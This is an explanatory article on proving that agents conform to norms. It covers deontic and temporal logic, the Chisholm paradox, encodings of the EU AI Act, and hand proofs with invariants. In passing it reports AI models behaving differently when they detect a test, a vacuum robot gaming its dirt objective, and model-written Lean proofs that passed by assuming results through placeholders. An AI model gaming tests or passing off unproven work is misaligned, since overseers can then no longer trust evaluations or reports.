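# Proving that an agent follows specified norms: hand proof, automated theorem proving and their limits

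## What does it mean to prove that an agent follows a norm?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip makers use it on processor designs, and railway suppliers use it on the software that controls underground trains. When the system is an agent, meaning something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, the requirement can be a norm, which is a rule about what the agent must, may or must not do. Norms come from ethics, law or the operator's policy. A developer can test an agent on many cases and count the violations, but a proof is meant to show that the agent will obey the norm in every case, including those nobody thought to test.

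*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists verification among the field's research priorities, and over 8,000 people signed the open letter based on that article. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) replied that words such as "guarantee" and "prove" are too strong for general artificial intelligence, meaning AI able to operate in any environment. Jilk's argument relies on exact definitions of an agent, a norm and obedience, which are general enough for most discussions of the subject.

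### Agents, norms and conformance

In each cycle, Jilk's agent outputs an action and then receives an input from its environment. The history is the record of all actions and inputs so far, and the agent's policy *P* is a function that maps each history to the next action. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so a page of rules and a neural network both count as policies if they map histories to actions.

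Write *H* for the set of all possible histories. A norm is then a subset *G* of *H*, containing the histories that the norm permits. (Jilk calls such a set a "deontology", after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules, and calls the histories in it Good.) The agent conforms if, from any permitted history, its next action leads to another permitted history, whatever input follows:

for every history *h* in *G* and every input *x*, the history *h* *P*(*h*) *x* is also in *G*.

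If the empty history is in *G*, then no run of the agent ever leaves *G*, because each run starts in *G* and every step keeps it there.

A toy agent makes this concrete. Imagine a pill dispenser with two possible inputs, "request" and "quiet", and two possible actions, "dose" and "wait". Its policy is to wait in the first cycle. After that, it gives a dose if the last input was a request and its own last action was not a dose, and otherwise it waits. The norm is that the dispenser must never give doses in two consecutive cycles. Over three cycles there are 64 possible histories, of which the norm permits 40. The dispenser can produce only eight of them, and since the third input arrives after the third action, four cases cover everything it can do:

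| Input in cycle 1 | Input in cycle 2 | Actions in cycles 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| request | request | wait, dose, wait |
| request | quiet | wait, dose, wait |
| quiet | request | wait, wait, dose |
| quiet | quiet | wait, wait, wait |

No row contains two consecutive doses, so the dispenser follows the norm for three cycles. A table cannot cover runs of every length, so the general case needs a short argument. The dispenser gives a dose only when its last action was not a dose, so it can never give two in a row.

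Jilk's definition is slightly stricter than ordinary conformance, which requires every run of the agent to satisfy the norm. Suppose the policy had an extra clause, "if you gave a dose in cycle 1, give one in every later cycle". The dispenser always waits in cycle 1, so the clause would never affect a run. The policy would still fail Jilk's test, because the norm permits a history that begins with a dose but forbids the action the policy prescribes next. Verification tools usually establish ordinary conformance.

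The definitions also contain a small flaw. Jilk wants norms to be "viable", so that an agent always has a permitted action, and the printed condition requires a permitted action for each possible next input. But the agent has to act before that input arrives. For example, the norm "give a dose in exactly those cycles in which the patient then asks for one" passes the condition because there is a right action for either input, yet no dispenser could obey it without foreseeing the request. The condition should instead require a single action that is permitted whatever the input, and Jilk's later argument relies on that stronger form. The flaw does no harm for norms that concern only actions, such as the ban on consecutive doses. Even a careful reader can miss such a mistake, though, and proofs about agents depend on definitions like this one.

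### Verification, validation and the formal model

Before anyone can prove that an agent follows a norm, someone has to write the norm in a formal language, often using a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. This formal version is the specification. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification is what people wanted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with two questions that engineers have long used: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

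The dispenser passes verification but could easily fail validation. If the patient asks in every cycle, it gives a dose every second cycle. If the drug needs two free cycles between doses, the patient receives too much, even though the proof is correct. Russell and colleagues give a similar example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. Because it can also empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

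We cannot remove this difficulty by verifying the specification too. As Russell and colleagues point out, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

A proof can also fail to protect anyone because it is about a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings, and the world may differ from that model. A theorem about an agent has the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the dispenser, φ would include the assumption that each "dose" command releases exactly one tablet. If the mechanism sticks and drops two, the patient swallows two tablets, but the history still shows a single dose and therefore satisfies the norm.

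Jilk ties the distinction between verification and validation to one in ethics. Verification means judging the agent's actions by rules, whereas validation requires considering consequences, since those are what people ultimately care about. This helps explain why validation is harder, but it is somewhat too neat, because some norms, such as a duty to ask for consent, are about conduct itself, and people can write those down wrongly too.

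### Deriving the specification, or checking every run

Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe two forms of formal verification in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. In deductive verification, one writes a logical description of the system, ψ_S, and derives the specification φ from it by the rules of logic. This is written ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ, read as "it is provable that the description implies the specification". For the dispenser, the description would contain the statement "if the agent gives a dose in cycle *k*+1, then it did not give one in cycle *k*", and the specification would follow in a line or two.

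The alternative is to build a formal model *M* that defines every possible run of the system, and to check that all of them satisfy the specification, written *M* ⊨ φ. A dispenser may run for years, and its histories grow without limit, but its next action depends only on its last action and the last input. After the first cycle, it is therefore always in one of four states. A program can cover runs of every length by visiting all four and confirming that none with "dose" as the last action leads to another dose. This approach works well for systems with a manageable number of states, but the program may run out of time or memory if there are too many.

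Dennis and Fisher used this approach with a robot that could step in to keep a person away from danger. Its decision component ranked candidate tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third. They fed the component every possible combination of rankings for two or three candidate tasks. Whenever it chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or the second, which showed that the component implemented Asimov's ordering correctly. Dennis and Fisher state that they did not address validation, which would ask whether the people around the robot would want that ordering.

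### Who finds the proof and who checks it

Several kinds of proof are common in this field. A hand proof is an argument that people write in ordinary mathematical prose for other people to read, such as the one-sentence argument about the dispenser's last action. An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a derivation of a statement from axioms without human guidance. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a formal model, as in the four-state example.

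A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, checks proofs that someone else supplies. In Lean, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, the user types commands, and the program turns them into a complete derivation called a proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that term against the rules of logic, and this check doesn't depend on which commands produced the term.

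The common division of these methods into "manual" and "automated" mixes two questions, who finds the proof and who checks it. Jilk uses the same division, showing that no automated procedure can decide conformance for agents in general, while leaving room for "manual proof" about a particular agent.

A person can find a proof and have a machine check it, which is how mathematicians traditionally used proof assistants. A machine can also find a proof that people then check, though human readers can miss errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI exercise in which one AI-generated attempt at first looked likely to be correct, until criticism from experts led to a reassessment.

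By 2026 machines often both find proofs and check them. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes almost two million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to sensibly inspect line by line, to which AI agents contributed proofs. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI agent wrote a proof, so a reader need not trust the agent's reasoning. This matters for verifying agents because Jilk counts the labour of proof as a heavy burden on developers, who must repeat it after every change to the code. That burden may be much lighter if a machine can find the proof and a kernel can check it.

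Machine checking still leaves some work to people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs that Lean had compiled, because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proof. Software can search for such placeholders, but a statement with a valid proof and the wrong meaning is harder to catch. For the pure mathematics in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, but the human authors did the validation themselves by comparing the formal statements with the results they had meant to prove.

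### Proof compared with testing

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a program has finitely many possible inputs, a tester can try them all, and the table for the dispenser's first three cycles is both a complete test and a proof. For most agents this is not feasible, so the tester has to reason from a sample.

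Suppose an agent violates its norm with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001, this chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So 2,995 trials without a violation support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would break the norm about ten times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take roughly three million trials without a violation.

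The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists this as a separate condition, and also requires that a pass reflect an underlying safety property that extends beyond the test items, rather than just a learned ability to pass. Both conditions can fail for AI models, which sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. By Kaur's account, testing can still be useful. For a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. But 520 prompts can barely distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

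A proof has no error rate of this kind because it covers every run of the formal model, including infinitely many that no tester could reach. It doesn't cover anything outside the model, so three thousand trials with a real dispenser might well reveal something that no proof about histories would show, such as that the mechanism sometimes drops two tablets.

Partial testing is also more useful than a partial proof. A few tests may expose a real fault, while an unfinished proof often leaves the developer unsure whether the agent is faulty or the proof just needs another step. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues thought it unrealistic to formally verify complete, complex systems. They recommended proving what one can about the core parts, testing the system widely, and telling regulators and users how extensive the proofs and tests were.

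## How is a norm turned into a formula, and how can one tell that the formula is right?

The ban on consecutive doses is easy to write as a formula because it concerns one agent and two actions. Norms from law and ethics are usually harder because they contain exceptions, deadlines and duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. A formula that looks like a faithful translation of such a norm can have consequences nobody intended. Logicians have developed several languages for this work, but none handles every feature well.

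### Standard deontic logic and the surgeon

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. O(*p*) means "it ought to be the case that *p*". O(¬*p*) then forbids *p*, and ¬O(¬*p*) permits it. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out the system with three axioms and two rules of inference:

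- **A1.** Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- **A2.** O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*)). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
- **A3.** O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Modus ponens.** From *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- **Necessitation.** From a proof of *p*, infer O(*p*).

Necessitation applies only to theorems. It doesn't let anyone conclude that a thing ought to be so because it is so.

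In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described an ordinary situation that this system cannot represent. Bringsjord and colleagues set their version in a hospital, with a surgeon named Jones. Here *s* stands for "Jones performs the life-saving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

1. O(*s*). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
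3. ¬*s* → O(¬*t*). If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. Jones doesn't operate.

All four could easily be true together. The derivation of a contradiction is short:

- By A2, statement 2 gives O(*s*) → O(*t*).
- With statement 1, modus ponens gives O(*t*), so Jones ought to tell the patient.
- Statements 3 and 4 give O(¬*t*), so Jones ought not to tell the patient.
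- By A3, O(*t*) implies ¬O(¬*t*), which contradicts the previous line.

In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a theorem prover that started from these four premises could prove that any agent conforms to any norm.

Statements 2 and 3 put the "if" in different places. Writing them alike removes the contradiction, but either way one of the norms loses its content. If statement 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from statement 1 alone, since *s* implies "if not *s*, then anything". For the same reason, statement 1 also implies O(¬*s* → *t*), so the formula gives no useful guidance for a surgeon who fails to operate. If statement 2 becomes *s* → O(*t*), it follows from statement 4, because an implication with a false condition is true.

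Logicians call a duty like the one in statement 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation. Even an agent that never breaks a duty needs such rules. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that people will sometimes fail in their duties, and a robot that works alongside them has to cope with the result.

### Obligations that depend on circumstances

Dyadic deontic logic makes the condition part of the operator. In the notation of *Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami 2020), O(*q* / *p*) means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. A common interpretation, which goes back to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis among others, ranks the possible outcomes. O(*q* / *p*) is true if *q* holds in the best of the outcomes in which *p* holds.

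For the surgeon there are four outcomes. The best is that Jones operates and tells the patient. If he doesn't operate, staying silent is better than making a false promise. Operating without telling the patient ranks somewhere below the best outcome. The norms then come out as follows:

- O(*s* / anything) is true, because Jones operates in the best outcome overall.
- O(*t* / *s*) is true, because he tells the patient in the best outcome in which he operates.
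- O(¬*t* / ¬*s*) is true, because he stays silent in the best outcome in which he doesn't.

When we consider all the outcomes, Jones ought to tell the patient, but when we consider only those without surgery, Jones ought not to. These statements don't conflict, since a duty that holds in general need not hold in a narrower set of circumstances. The drawback is that a reasoner can no longer assume that a general duty still applies after learning more about the situation.

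The remaining question is what Jones should do now. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a version of dyadic logic that separates ideal obligations, which depend on everything that could have happened, from actual obligations, which depend on what is still possible. In the example, Jones has an ideal obligation to operate and tell the patient. Once it is settled that he won't operate, his actual obligation is to say nothing about an operation.

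### Who must act, and when

None of these operators refers to an agent. "It ought to be that the patient has the drug" doesn't specify whether the dispenser, a nurse or the pharmacist has to act. Logics of agency therefore add an operator for "agent *a* sees to it that *p*", and another for "*a* ought to see to it that *p*". Bringsjord and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher John Horty, and stress that the second does not mean "it ought to be that *a* sees to it that *p*". For example, if an agent bets and wins in the best possible outcome, it doesn't follow that the agent ought to bet.

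With such an operator, Bringsjord and colleagues sketch Asimov's first law as the rule that, for every robot *x*, human *y* and state of affairs *p*, if *p* would injure *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. Read literally, this makes every robot responsible for preventing every injury to every person, wherever they are. Asimov's wording arguably has the same consequence, since it forbids a robot to allow harm "through inaction", but the formula makes that consequence harder to overlook.

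Norms also have to specify when something must happen. Temporal logic describes whole runs of a system, using operators such as "always" (often written G) and "next" (often written X), which refers to the following cycle. The table gives three norms for the pill dispenser, where "dose" and "request" describe the action and the input of the current cycle.

| Norm | Formula | Does the dispenser conform? |
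|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never give doses in two consecutive cycles | always(dose → next(¬dose)) | Yes |
| Deadline: answer every request with a dose within two cycles | always(request → (next(dose) ∨ next(next(dose)))) | No |
| Rule with an exception: answer every request with a dose in the next cycle, unless the dispenser has just given one | always((request ∧ ¬dose) → next(dose)) | Yes |

The dispenser misses the deadline because it does not keep track of unanswered requests. Suppose the patient asks in cycles 1 and 2 and then stays quiet. The dispenser gives a dose in cycle 2 and waits in cycle 3, as it must. By cycle 4 the last input is "quiet", so it waits again, and the second request goes unanswered. This fault is unrelated to the ban on consecutive doses, and a proof about that ban would not reveal it.

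Small differences between temporal operators can also change a norm. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required providers of high-risk AI systems to have them assessed before placing them on the market. This should be formalized as "not on the market until assessed", using the "weak until" operator, which allows the wait to last forever. The standard "until" operator also requires that the assessment eventually takes place, so a provider who abandoned an unassessed product before selling it would break the formula without breaking the law.

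Temporal formulas only describe runs and contain no "ought". They act as norms because the developer requires every run to satisfy them. This suits model checkers well, but a duty that arises after a violation must be written as an explicit rule about what happens next.

### Rules with "unless"

Few people who know what a care robot should do can write temporal logic. With SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), philosophers, lawyers and domain experts write the norms in English, following a fixed pattern, and engineers then translate them. The experts start from general principles and the robot's capabilities, draft a rule, look for conflicts and refine it until none remain. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work through an example from a nursing home. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains,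 it should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

The translation depends on the meaning of "unless". It is tempting to read "*p* unless *q*" as "*p* if and only if not *q*", but Troquard and colleagues argue that this is too strong. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". One can add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradicting oneself, so the original sentence doesn't say that Ana will be absent if she is in Rome. It says only that if she is not in Rome, she attends. The phrase "in which case" supplies the other half. "*p* unless *q*, in which case *r*" therefore means:

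(¬*q* → *p*) ∧ (*q* → *r*)

Applying this definition twice turns the curtain rule into three cases for a user who asks the robot to open the curtains:

- If the user is dressed, the robot has an obligation to open them.
- If the user is undressed and not highly distressed, it has an obligation not to open them and an obligation to explain.
- If the user is undressed and highly distressed, it has an obligation to open them.

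Each "unless" applies only inside the case before it, so the order of the exceptions matters. Engineers must also spot ambiguous words. In the original English rule, the user "tells" the robot to do something and the robot "tells" the user something, and the two senses of "tells" need different symbols.

The result is plain propositional logic, which many existing tools can process. But the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation not to open them are two separate variables, and nothing in propositional logic makes them conflict. If another SLEEC rule produced both at once, a solver would report no inconsistency unless someone had added a counterpart of axiom A3. Troquard and colleagues mention two tools by other researchers that look for conflicting and redundant SLEEC rules.

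### Encoding the EU AI Act

Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, tried these logics on the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Lawniczak first listed what a logic would have to express: obligations, exceptions, vague terms, time, agency, agents' beliefs and contrary-to-duty obligations. Lawniczak then encoded sample articles in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using two of its tools. Sledgehammer passes a statement to automated theorem provers. Nitpick searches for a counterexample or for a model, which is a small imaginary world in which all the given statements are true.

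Simple prohibitions caused no difficulty. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. Sledgehammer proved that a system with all the relevant features ought to be prohibited. When Lawniczak left out the purpose of distorting behaviour, Nitpick found a counterexample, as it should have. Exceptions also worked, but only because Lawniczak wrote each one as a separate rule.

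Article 16 was harder. Lawniczak reduced part of it to four statements:

1. A high-risk system ought to comply with the requirements.
2. If it does not comply, the provider ought to inform the authorities.
3. It ought to be that if the system complies, the provider does not inform them.
4. This particular system does not comply.

This has the structure of Chisholm's paradox. In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model, and Sledgehammer proved both that the provider ought to inform the authorities and that it ought not to. To show how serious this was, Lawniczak had also defined a property called "kill everyone", which appeared in none of the rules, and Sledgehammer proved that the system ought to have it.

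Lawniczak then kept the same formulas but replaced the underlying logic with Carmo and Jones's dyadic version. With this change, Nitpick found a model, Sledgehammer could prove the duty to inform, and the absurd conclusions no longer followed.

The encoding passed its consistency check, but it still doesn't quite express what the article means. The formulas stayed the same, so they don't use the conditional operator, and every duty in them holds relative to all circumstances. Carmo and Jones's logic merges compatible duties. As long as a system could comply without anyone informing the authorities, statements 1 and 3 merge into a duty to comply and not inform, which holds alongside the duty to inform. No contradiction follows, because this logic has no counterpart of axiom A3, but nobody could fulfil both duties. Writing statement 2 as O(inform / not compliant) would separate the two duties.

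Agency was the hardest feature to formalize. Many of the Act's duties fall on one party because another has failed, as when a national authority must restrict or suspend a testing body that neglects its obligations. Lawniczak first tried an existing logic with "sees to it that" and temporal operators, but Nitpick found no model for it, apparently because all of the logic's models are infinite. Lawniczak then built two extensions of the dyadic logic. One could express duties only for generic roles such as "the provider". The other could describe individual agents and their relations, but Nitpick failed on its contrary-to-duty examples. The work did not produce a single logic that covers the whole Act, and Lawniczak left time, vagueness and beliefs for later.

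### The smart home that would not evacuate

A set of formulas can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a case from their own work, in which a smart home had to decide what to do about a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. The developers gave the house four causal mechanisms:

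- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if it attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

They also assigned utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. Having the lights on scored −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored +10. An action was permissible only if it met five conditions:

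1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is the means by which a positive one comes about.
5. The total utility of the consequences is positive.

For the fourth condition, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The house could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither:

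| Action | Result | Total utility | Condition that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| Lights only | People stay in danger | −1 | 5 |
| Evacuation attempt only | People cannot see and stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| Both | People leave and are safe | +9 | 4 |

Doing both is obviously right and has by far the highest total. But without the lights, people could not see, would not leave and would not be safe, so the lights are a means to safety. Since the lights have a utility of −1, the fourth condition forbids using them, and the house did not evacuate.

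For that last row, the table lists only the condition that Dennis and Fisher blame. Their published example, which they had simplified, has two further problems that they don't discuss. It lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, so the second condition forbids the action too. The only intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the example gives that outcome no utility of its own. If missing utilities count as zero, the third condition fails, and the house would not evacuate in daylight either.

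The developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, downstream consequence of the lights being on. People's safety depends on the lights but not on the electricity bill, so the fourth condition would no longer apply. This seems reasonable for light bulbs but is risky in general, because someone could equally describe a patient's death as a downstream consequence of removing their organs, and the principle is meant to forbid that kind of act.

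Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' claim that a system is "correct by construction" when its values are explicit and the people affected can inspect and approve them. Each line of the model looks sensible by itself: electricity costs something, safety matters much more, and most people would accept that one shouldn't use a harm as a means to a good end. The error appears only when someone works out what these lines imply together. The developers missed it because, as they admit, they had not fully grasped the conditions of the principle, and there is little reason to expect a resident or a fire officer to have done better.

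### Checks that catch a wrong formula

Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to check scenarios in which the right action is clear and confirm that the system chooses it. For the smart home, they tried to verify that the system always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. They also considered an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing in a field with power lines, a field containing people, an empty road or an empty field. They checked every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. Such checks can cover many cases at once, but somebody has to think of the scenario and know the right answer.

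A consistency check needs neither. It uses a model finder to search for a situation in which all the norms and facts are true together. This check immediately exposed the problem with Article 16 in standard deontic logic. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the same precaution in its definition of a valid conclusion. A claim follows from premises only if the premises are consistent and adding the claim's negation makes them inconsistent. Without the first requirement, every claim would follow from contradictory premises.

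The smart home's rules would have passed a consistency check because they contain no contradiction. A check for viability in Jilk's sense would have caught the problem, since the house had no permitted action in a fire at night. Even doing nothing was forbidden. A program could have discovered this without being told what the house should do in a fire.

One can also check a formula by translating it back into ordinary language. *A validation process for a legal formalization method* (2023) describes software that recovers the legal text from its formal version, so that a lawyer can check the encoding without reading logic. This should catch a missing condition or a misplaced "or". It would probably not have helped the smart home's developers, because a faithful paraphrase of their rules would have looked as sensible as the rules did.

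### How far do independent encodings agree?

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who separately turn the same norm into a formula arrive at much the same result, as they would if the task were mechanical. Three legally trained research assistants encoded sections of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on deontic logic. In the first week, they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement without contact with one another. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. Witt and colleagues measured the share of terms and rules that each pair of coders had in common.

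| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Even after the clean-up removed superficial differences such as spelling conventions and verb tenses, fewer than two in five rules matched in the better week.

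These figures overstate the disagreement about what the law means, because the program compared text, not logical content. One coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. Two coders wrote the same exclusion for computer programs in different but valid ways, one as a condition inside a rule and the other as a separate exception that overrides the rule. The experiment also had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show precisely how much the meeting helped. It does show that the coders made many choices that the statute did not specify. Witt and colleagues found that some of these choices needed legal research, and that others could not be settled in advance because they depend on the facts of a future case.

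Such errors can be expensive. In Australia's "robodebt" system, an example cited by Witt and colleagues, legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found a way to compare the meaning of two encodings of the same norm. They asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. For each pair of encodings, they matched the corresponding conditions and used a solver to find every combination of facts on which the two gave different verdicts. Of the 360 pairs, 304 overlapped enough to compare usefully, and only about half of these were logically equivalent.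 Pairs with more similar structures did not disagree on noticeably fewer cases, so a reviewer cannot judge whether two encodings agree by how similar they look.

Some of the disagreements reflected uncertainty in the law. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. The encodings by eight models split evenly on whether a system marketed to police forces for this purpose was illegal. Four treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the other four also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also read the clause differently. Better translation would not settle this, because people first have to decide what the norm is.

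Other disagreements were plain mistakes. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate. One model's encoding required both that the seller had drafted the term in advance and that the seller could not prove it had been negotiated, when either should have been enough. The comparison exposed this error because two other encodings had the condition right. But one of those two shared a different error with the faulty encoding, so the solver found no disagreement between them on that point. Comparing encodings cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share, which is a serious limitation if language models tend to misread a text in the same way.

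The experiment also put the models at some disadvantage, because they were given only the article itself, without the definitions, official guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. A language model also matched the conditions, and Vernie and Grabmair could measure how consistent its matches were but not how often they were right.

Language models have become very good at producing logic that yields correct answers. Ganguly and colleagues trained models to write programs for a logic solver and repair them using its feedback. Across 7,254 problems, the per-attempt accuracy of their smallest model rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and their largest reached 99.5%. The share of problems that the small model solved in all four of its attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. But these scores measure final answers, and Ganguly and colleagues caution that a solver's success does not guarantee a faithful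 translation. If a model leaves out a premise, the solver may return a valid result about a different problem. A new norm for an agent also lacks the answer key that the benchmark problems have.

For law, the closest thing to a known correct answer is an official decision. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes several attempts to check encodings against one. Mlang, a tool that runs an encoding of French tax law, passed all 476 usable test cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. For Italy's electoral law, competing readings produce different sets of elected deputies when applied to the 2022 votes, and only one reading reproduces the official result. But as *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out, only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and only for provisions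 that someone has disputed before them. A developer who encodes a norm for a new kind of agent will often have no decided cases to compare it with.

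## How does a person prove conformance by hand?

Once people have settled on a specification, someone has to show that every run of the agent satisfies it. There are usually infinitely many runs, so a hand proof has to deal with all of them together. The usual way is to find an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the agent preserves. The proof then has three parts:

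1. The invariant is true before the agent's first action.
2. If the invariant is true before a step, it is still true afterwards, whatever input arrives.
3. As long as the invariant is true, the agent has not broken the norm.

The first two parts show by induction that the invariant is true throughout every run, and the third turns this into conformance.

### Choosing the invariant

Choosing an invariant is often the hard part, because the norm itself may not work as one. Suppose an engineer programs the pill dispenser to use an electronic lock, which is open at the start. In each cycle, if the last input was a request and the lock is open, the program gives a dose and closes the lock. Otherwise it waits and opens the lock. The dispenser behaves exactly as before, so it never gives doses in two consecutive cycles.

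The second part of the proof fails if the invariant is only "there have been no consecutive doses so far". Suppose the last action was a dose and the lock is open. The dispenser has not yet broken the norm, but it will in the next cycle if the patient has just made a request. The proof has to show why this situation never arises.

The solution is to add "and if the last action was a dose, the lock is closed". The longer statement is true at the start, when there has been no dose. Every dose closes the lock, and the program opens it only in cycles where it waits, so the added clause stays true after every step. Since the program gives a dose only when the lock is open, it can never give two in a row.

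Jilk's definition of conformance in effect requires the norm itself to be an invariant, so the dispenser with a harmless extra clause about cycle 1 failed his test. A person free to choose the invariant can include "the dispenser waited in cycle 1" in it and complete the proof.

In *Teaching Concurrency*, Lamport (2009) argues that people who don't know an algorithm's invariant don't completely understand why it works. In his example, several programs arranged in a circle run at the same time. Each writes a 1 in its own box, which initially contains 0, and then copies the contents of its neighbour's box. When all have finished, at least one of them has copied a 1. The last program to copy must find a 1, but being last can't be the reason, because what a program does depends only on the current state, and nothing in the state marks a program as the last.

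Lamport leaves the reader to find an invariant. One that works is "every program that has completed its first step has a 1 in its box, and either some program has not finished or some program has copied a 1".

### Carrying the argument through a program

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for reasoning about programs line by line. A Hoare triple, now usually written {P} Q {R}, means that if P is true before the program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes. Three of Hoare's rules are enough for the dispenser:

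- **Assignment.** The instruction "x := f" gives x the value f. For R to be true afterwards, R must be true beforehand with f in place of x.
- **Composition.** If {P} Q₁ {R} and {R} Q₂ {S}, then running Q₁ and then Q₂ leads from P to S.
- **Iteration.** If one pass through a loop preserves P, so does any number of passes.

Let P be the clause "if last = dose, then lock = closed". When the dispenser gives a dose, it executes "last := dose; lock := closed". We work backwards from P by replacing "lock" with "closed", which gives "if last = dose, then closed = closed". This is always true. When the dispenser waits, it executes "last := wait; lock := open". The same method gives "if wait = dose, then open = closed", which is true because its condition is false. Both branches preserve P, so every cycle preserves P.

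We add the variable "last" because the norm is about earlier actions, so the state has to record them. The program never uses it to decide anything. In a note on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport writes that such history variables may be necessary when the requirement concerns history. Where they can be avoided, he finds proofs without them more informative about the algorithm.

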